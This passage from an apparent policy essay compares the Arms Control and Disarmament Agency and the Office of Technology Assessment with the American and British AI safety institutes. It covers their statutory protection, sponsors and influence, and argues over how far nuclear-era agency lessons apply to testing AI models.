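The table applies the six factors to ACDA, OTA and the two AI institutes. None of the studies makes this comparison, so the entries are judgements based on each body's history, and some are debatable.

| Factor | ACDA | OTA | CAISI | British institute |
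|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Strong: the 1961 Act | Strong: a law of 1972 | Weak: a bill has passed one House committee | Weak: the promised law has not followed |
| Location | Partial: separate, but with a director under the secretary of state | Partial: beyond the president's control, but part of Congress's own budget | Weak: a unit inside the Commerce Department | Weak: part of a ministry |
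| Appointments | Weak: presidents chose sceptics, and Helms could block nominees | Strong: a board from both parties chose the director | Weak: the White House removed a director after four days | Weak: no law limits the government's choice |
| Sponsors | Partial: both parties in 1961, almost nobody by December 1996 | Partial: both parties, but only in Congress | Partial: both parties on the House committee, but an unreliable White House | Strong: the Conservatives founded it and Labour kept it |
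| Outside constituency | Weak: few outsiders defended it in 1997 | Weak: scientists valued its reports, but few voters knew of it | Partial: OpenAI has asked for it to have more money | Partial: companies publish its findings, but few voters know of it |
| Needed product | Partial: treaty drafts and technical advice, until others could supply them | Weak: committees could ask other advisers | Partial: it tests models, but the NSA now leads on cyberattacks | Strong: regulators and the cyber security centre use its work |

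Adding up the entries in each column would be misleading. OTA has two strong entries and closed after 23 years, while CAISI has none and is still open. But CAISI is only three years old. Four of the seven studies that looked at very young agencies found them at greater risk, though two found the opposite, so neither institute's survival so far proves much.

The table is more useful for finding where an agency could be attacked. OTA's opponents ignored the careful rules for choosing its director and attacked its funding. Helms could not pass his bill against ACDA, so he used its vacant posts and the treaty Clinton wanted. The British institute's strengths depend on people continuing to find it useful, and a minister who didn't find it useful could merge it into another part of the ministry without asking Parliament.

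A weak entry for location may be less worrying for a new body than for an old one, because a young agency inside a large department can use its host's lawyers, payroll and allies in Congress. If the New Deal pattern holds for AI institutes, being inside NIST may have protected CAISI in its first years but could become a disadvantage later. The evidence is limited to 63 agencies founded during the Depression, but it does suggest that CAISI's supporters need not ask for independence first.

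### Surviving without influence

Every study described so far measures whether an agency exists, not whether it has influence. ACDA lasted nearly 38 years, but it lost much of its influence within twelve, in Nixon's purge of 1973. Data like Lewis's would not show that loss, or that ACDA regained some influence under Paul Warnke and, later, on chemical weapons.

Carpenter and Lewis (2004) argue in *Political Learning from Rare Events* that politicians hesitate to close an agency because the decision is irreversible and a replacement costs money. Ignoring an agency has neither drawback, which helps explain why an agency can survive without having influence. Nixon could leave ACDA's director out of important conversations without asking Congress, and Carter could reverse this a few years later by putting Warnke in charge of the talks. A president who dislikes an agency's advice may therefore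 find it easier to ignore the agency than to close it. A statute makes an agency harder to close but does almost nothing to stop a president from ignoring it.

The British institute is in the opposite position, with more influence than legal protection.

For ACDA, good signs of influence were who led the negotiations and whether the president heard its objections. For an AI institute, it would be more useful to ask these questions:

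- Do companies change their models after a test?
- Do ministers or presidents wait for the results before they decide what to do about a model?
- Can the testers publish findings that embarrass a company or the government?

CAISI's record for 2026 is mixed by these tests, though checking only whether the centre was open would not show this. It gained access to more models, but its results had little apparent effect on the government's decisions, and it could publish less.

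### Do nuclear comparisons mislead?

Some people think that comparisons with nuclear weapons confuse the debate about AI, and they have good reasons. A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and which inspectors can weigh, whereas anyone who obtains an AI model's files can copy them at almost no cost. Governments own all the warheads, but private companies build the most advanced AI models and sell access to millions of customers. AI models also have ordinary uses, which warheads do not. For example, a model that finds a flaw in a bank's software can help the bank repair it. Because of these differences, we can learn little about how to limit AI from a treaty that counts missiles.

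This is a strong argument against borrowing the content of arms control, such as numerical limits or the theory of strategic stability, but a weaker one against comparing the agencies. ACDA lost influence because presidents distrusted its directors, other departments had more staff and it gradually lost its supporters, none of which had much to do with the physics of bombs. OTA studied many subjects besides weapons and also lost its sponsors. Government experts on almost any subject could have the same troubles.

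ACDA advised on treaties between states, and other parts of the government held most of the American secrets it needed. When the Pentagon refused to share its data, the president could in principle order it to. The AI institutes, however, test private products, largely with the companies' consent. If a company refuses to hand over a model, even a president or prime minister who fully supports the institutes may not be able to help them.

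Because the institutes need companies' consent to test their models, they also have a reason to avoid offending them. ACDA had a similar difficulty with the Atomic Energy Commission, which decided who could see secret data on warheads. But the commission could not use a private auditor instead, as an AI company can under the White House accord.

The work of AI safety institutes also goes out of date faster than ACDA's did. The draft treaty that Averell Harriman took to Moscow in July 1963 was almost a year old but still useful, because the Soviet Union and the United States were testing the same kinds of weapons in the same places. An AI company may replace a model within months of a test. Institutes can prepare test methods in advance, much as ACDA prepared treaty texts, but they have to keep revising the methods and repeating the tests. A flat budget therefore harms them more than it harmed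 ACDA.

ACDA could at least show Congress a signed treaty. If an AI safety institute finds a dangerous weakness and the company fixes it before release, the public may never hear of it. This makes good testing hard to defend when ministers are looking for savings.

The institutes may have an advantage that ACDA never had, which is support from industry. No large industry made money from arms control, whereas an AI company may gain from a government test that reassures its customers. OpenAI's request for more support for CAISI is an early sign of this backing. But companies probably support a tester partly because it cannot force them to do anything, and their support might fade if it could.

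Legal power might be worth having even though the institutes would probably lose some support in the industry. In the comparison by Kuipers and colleagues, three of the four studies that checked found that regulatory agencies were more likely than others to survive, while two of three found that advisory bodies were less likely to. Compulsory testing would make the institutes more like regulators, and they would no longer need a company's permission to do their work.
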